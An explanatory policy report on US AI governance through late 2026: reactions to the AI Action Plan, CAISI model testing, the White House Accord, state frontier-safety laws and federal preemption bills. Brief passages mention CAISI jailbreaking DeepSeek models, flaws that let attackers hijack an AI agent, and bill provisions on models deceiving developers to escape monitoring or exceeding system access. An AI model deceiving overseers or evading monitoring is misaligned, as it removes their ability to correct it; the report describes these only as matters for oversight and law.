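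Mowshowitz had noticed the language in his first review but set it aside to judge the proposals. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that the plan was one of the worst pieces of AI policy he had seen, and said he could not understand why so many reasonable people were praising it.

Habryka judged about half of the plan's headings harmful, mainly because they would speed up AI. He thought the support for American chip factories was especially bad. Only a few places can make the most advanced chips, which would make it easier for governments to enforce a future agreement to slow AI down, and new factories would make it harder. He liked the research on control and the work on incident response, but thought they mattered much less.

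He also argued that the rhetoric was the most important part of the plan. The document had no legal force and many of its provisions were vague, so he thought officials would interpret them in the spirit of the introduction. They could easily drop a safety measure that hindered the race or add a new measure that served it.

Mowshowitz replied that he had expected even worse rhetoric and could hardly imagine a better plan from the people who had to approve it. After the two of them talked, he accepted that he should have put more weight on the language. A week after the first review, he published a second post on LessWrong that gave it more weight. He still thought the individual proposals were about as good as anyone could have hoped for. But he now warned that talk of a race would push China to race harder and make international cooperation more difficult, although none of the proposals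 did so directly. He also worried that officials would take praise for the good proposals as approval of the whole approach.

By then Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had explained the plan in public, and the policy analyst Peter Wildeford had summarised his remarks. Kratsios said fear of hypothetical risks had driven Biden's AI policy. He said CAISI would focus on the science of measurement instead of vague ideas of safety. Mowshowitz thought this would exclude the most important problems. Kratsios also rejected a single AI law and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields, such as medicine or transport. That would leave general-purpose models with no obvious regulator until someone put them to a particular use. Kratsios was less concerned about chip smuggling than about Chinese front companies using legally exported chips. In the week of the plan's release, however,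 Transformer had noted a *Financial Times* investigation that found at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in the preceding months.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's second post went further than he did and called the plan the worst yet on AI safety, behind even the AI companies' own plans, which at least include conditions under which a company might slow down. The comparison is partly fair. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets danger levels that trigger extra safeguards, and the Action Plan has nothing similar. The plan also did not restore the reporting duty in Biden's order, but that order had been revoked six months earlier, and the plan did not weaken any company's framework. The commenter was also wrong to suggest that the plan would make the FCC ban state AI rules, since under the plan the FCC would only evaluate them.

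Mowshowitz compared the plan with what this administration might otherwise have published, and the testing and DNA provisions were real gains by that standard. The plan plainly fell short of the commenter's standard, which was what would be needed to make AI safe. In practice, they disagreed about whether officials would act on the useful details or on the call to race.

Ball's account partly supports both sides. He had expected criticism from every direction, and told Statecraft that the warm reception gave the plan prestige inside the government and made agencies more eager to carry it out. Praise from safety writers may therefore have helped the provisions they liked. But agencies were also citing the plan for projects it had not directly recommended, which fits Habryka's prediction that its general spirit would matter more than its text.

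### What followed by December 2026

CAISI acted on the plan's call to evaluate Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance and security. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

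CAISI also kept testing American systems under its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of computers the agent was using, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. This useful cooperation continued despite the race language, but it dealt with security against attackers, not with whether a model might itself act against its users.

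It is still unclear how much the government has spent on the interpretability and control programme, so Transformer's question about money remains open.

In June 2026 Trump signed another executive order on advanced AI, which told the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on protecting information systems, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The administration developed a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not make it public. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules and that the public should be able to oversee the government's reviews.

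On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. However, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

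Ball had told Statecraft that officials tend to carry out the parts of an executive order that have deadlines. The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

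The controls come closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the Action Plan. Companies are to monitor "the alignment of models" and make sure models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

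## State laws, company lobbying and the later attempts to override the states

In a September 2025 LessWrong post, Stein-Perlman compared the large AI companies' public statements about regulation. According to the post, every American frontier developer except Anthropic wanted Congress to override state AI laws, even without adequate federal rules to replace them. Stein-Perlman also judged that strong regulation was "not on the table" and that all these companies opposed it to some degree.

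### What the companies wanted

The survey recorded these positions:

| Company | Overriding state laws | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Against | For | Criticism from its policy head, Jack Clark |
| OpenAI | For | Against | None recorded |
| Google | For, alongside a light federal framework | None recorded | Against, through trade groups |
| Meta | For | "A step in [the right] direction", after the legislature passed it | Against, through trade groups |
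| Amazon and Microsoft | For, through lobbyists | None recorded | Against, through trade groups |

Companies' positions are less certain when they were expressed through trade groups. Tech:NYC, for example, represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and could oppose a bill that one of them had little objection to.

The companies' own statements support most of the survey. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In August it asked California's governor to treat developers as meeting the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which OpenAI had already done.

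Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The New York Times* in June 2025 that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt, but that a federal transparency standard could replace them. Anthropic therefore opposed preemption only if it came without a federal standard. Google's support for a federal framework seems inconsistent with the claim that every other company would accept preemption without an adequate one, though Stein-Perlman might not have considered a light framework adequate.

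The survey itself includes an exception to the claim that every company opposed strong regulation. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing and a way to shut models down. Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic stayed neutral on the final version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The survey dates OpenAI, Meta and Google's support for a federal moratorium to August 2025, which looks like a mistake because the Senate had removed the moratorium on 1 July.

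A new kind of lobbying began in August and September, when three super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, announced that they would back candidates friendly to the industry. Leading the Future reportedly had more than $100 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was involved. Meta reportedly put tens of millions into each of the other two, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a news report from December, described a $150 million lobbying war in which Americans for Responsible Innovation used money from safety-focused donors to defend state laws.

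### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 became a frontier safety bill only after the Senate vote. On 9 July 2025 its author expanded it into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The new text drew on advice from an expert group that Newsom had convened. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It has four main requirements for large frontier developers:

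- Publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments.
- Report critical safety incidents, such as harm caused by the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
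- Refrain from punishing employees who disclose serious dangers.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. The amended law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, lets the state's financial regulator write some rules, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law that also requires outside audits.

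Stein-Perlman doubted that either law would matter much but admitted to not really understanding why some experts were more hopeful. Bullock (2026) gave evidence for both views in *Congress Should Do Something*. He noted that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. He also doubted that Illinois's audits would stay rigorous, because each company pays its own auditor and the law does not clearly let the state set detailed standards.

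But the same article called the state laws extremely influential. When members of Congress drafted a federal bill in 2026, they copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. CSIS likewise saw an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Stein-Perlman was probably right that a careless company could satisfy these laws without becoming much safer, but the experts had good reason for hope because Congress could start from a tested text.

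### The case for one federal rule

A company that sells the same model in every state has an interest in a single set of rules. If California required one safety test and New York another, the company would have to do both. If two states made contradictory demands, it might have to build separate products or leave one market. Smaller companies would find it hardest to comply with different rules in each state.

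Dean Ball, who had led the drafting of the Action Plan, turned this argument into a proposed law after leaving the government. In *Be It Enacted*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he offered opponents of state AI laws a three-year pause on certain state laws and offered safety advocates two permanent federal requirements. Companies that spent enough on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks, and those with enough users would have to publish a model specification, which sets out how they intend their models to behave.

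Ball measured research spending because a test based on customers would miss companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. The pause would cover state rules for developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. People could still sue developers under the common law, and states could still apply general laws on fraud, privacy and civil rights. Ball argued that nobody yet knew what good AI rules looked like, so a few years of restraint would prevent serious mistakes.

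He conceded that preemption usually works best once people agree on the right rules, and that people did not agree on them. His worry about conflicting laws is more convincing for laws on discrimination and pricing than for laws on frontier safety. Bullock found the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially identical. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company that reports within the shortest deadline meets them all.

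Critics of preemption mainly replied that the proposals Congress kept receiving were much weaker than Ball's, because they removed state rules and put little or nothing in their place. A weak federal standard could also do lasting harm, since states have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has. Bullock warned that if Congress set a modest standard in 2026 and barred the states from going further, the country might keep that standard even as the risks grew.

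### From the defence bill to the White House framework

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which members of Congress are reluctant to vote down. Unlike the July budget bill, the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, called the measure controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Republicans removed the measure in early December. The AI provisions in the bill that Congress passed concerned how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

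President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered inconsistent with federal policy. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reported that states with "onerous" laws could also lose any remaining BEAD money not meant for building networks. The order could not cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and no federal statute on frontier safety existed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

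The administration also pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a draft federal framework on children's safety, consumer protection, platform liability and intellectual property.

In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework for Congress. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, but they could not penalise developers for crimes that other people committed with the developers' models. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

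Mowshowitz, reviewing the framework on LessWrong, was pleased that the White House now wanted Congress to make policy, and he praised the framework's protections against government censorship. He could not support it, however, because it addressed frontier risks only as a national security matter for federal agencies to understand and contained no transparency requirement. He thought it would mainly override SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them. He said he might accept a well-written bill that exempted state laws on frontier risk. Ball backed the framework, though it lacked the disclosure duties he had proposed.

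### The Great American AI Act

The administration's attitude began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support a bill.

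The draft offered much more than earlier proposals. CAISI would become a separate regulator with $100 million a year. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to regular audits by licensed outside organisations. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the frameworks, which would deal with bare ones such as xAI's.

In return, the draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said this could override all three state frontier laws. Bullock expected it to apply much more broadly, because courts tend to look at what a law does, not how its drafters describe it. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk, because federal law already controlled how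 slaughterhouses operated and the sales ban in effect regulated them. A state law on how chatbots treat children might fail in the same way if a company could obey it only by retraining its model.

Bullock concluded that the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He wanted narrower preemption, and thought most of the AI safety community would support or tolerate a bill that replaced only the state frontier laws. Federal action had also become more urgent after 12 June, when the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock saw this as a sign that officials would improvise restrictions if Congress did not give them a proper legal process.

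Others rejected the exchange. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as ArcaMax reported. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

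### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Congressman Jay Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues responded quickly, introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The act kept the draft's frontier safety rules and dropped most of the rest. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presented it as a way to avoid a "patchwork of state regulations". The act would override state law only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace.

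The federal duties were stricter than California's in several ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. It also counts a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding.

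In the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Canary Institute admired these changes but saw a serious gap, because nothing in the bill tied the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency rules, perhaps on free speech grounds, states would still be barred from replacing them. The institute said one more sentence in the bill could fix this. It also regretted the loss of the earlier draft's whistleblower protections and noted that the bill gave officials no power to demand documents after an incident.

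In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. It would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security, a spokesperson told AFP (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). That went beyond the transparency rules Anthropic had favoured in 2025. But Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that some Democrats feared Republicans would rush through a bill of their choosing after the November elections, before a new Congress took office.

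By 4 December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable change in what was politically acceptable. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

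The change has made Republican support harder to win. Obernolte, who wanted preemption from the start, has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Trahan is still talking to him, so preemption could return in exchange for Republican votes.

### One state law under each proposal

Suppose a state requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents, and enforces both duties with civil fines. A company in the state then discovers that hackers have stolen the weights of its best model. Each proposal would have had a different effect on the state's power to make the company report the theft:

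| Proposal | What happens to the state law | What federal rules replace it |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | The state cannot enforce it for ten years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | The state cannot enforce it for five years if it takes the new broadband money | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | It stays in force, but the state might lose funding if the law hinders a particular federal award | None |
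| Executive order, December 2025 | It stays in force unless a court blocks it, and the state might lose some broadband money | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress would probably override it | No duty to publish plans or report incidents |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | The state probably cannot enforce most of it for three years | Published plans, audits, and incident reports within 15 days |
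| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Federal law overrides it with no end date | Published plans, audits, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| The three bills of December 2026 | It stays in force wherever it is stronger than the federal rules | New federal evaluations and power to block dangerous models |

The result under the Great American AI Act is the hardest to predict. Its definition of development included the tests a company runs before deciding whether to release a model. Those tests are the main subject of a safety plan, so the act would almost certainly have overridden the duty to publish the plan. But the draft also exempted state rules on "post-deployment activities". If the hackers stole a model that was already on sale, the state could at least have argued that its reporting rule still applied.

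The state would have lost that argument under the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that reserved incident reporting for federal law alone. The company would have had to report the theft to the Commerce Department within three days. The state's attorney general could have opted in to receive copies of some federal reports, but could not have used the state's reporting law to demand a report.
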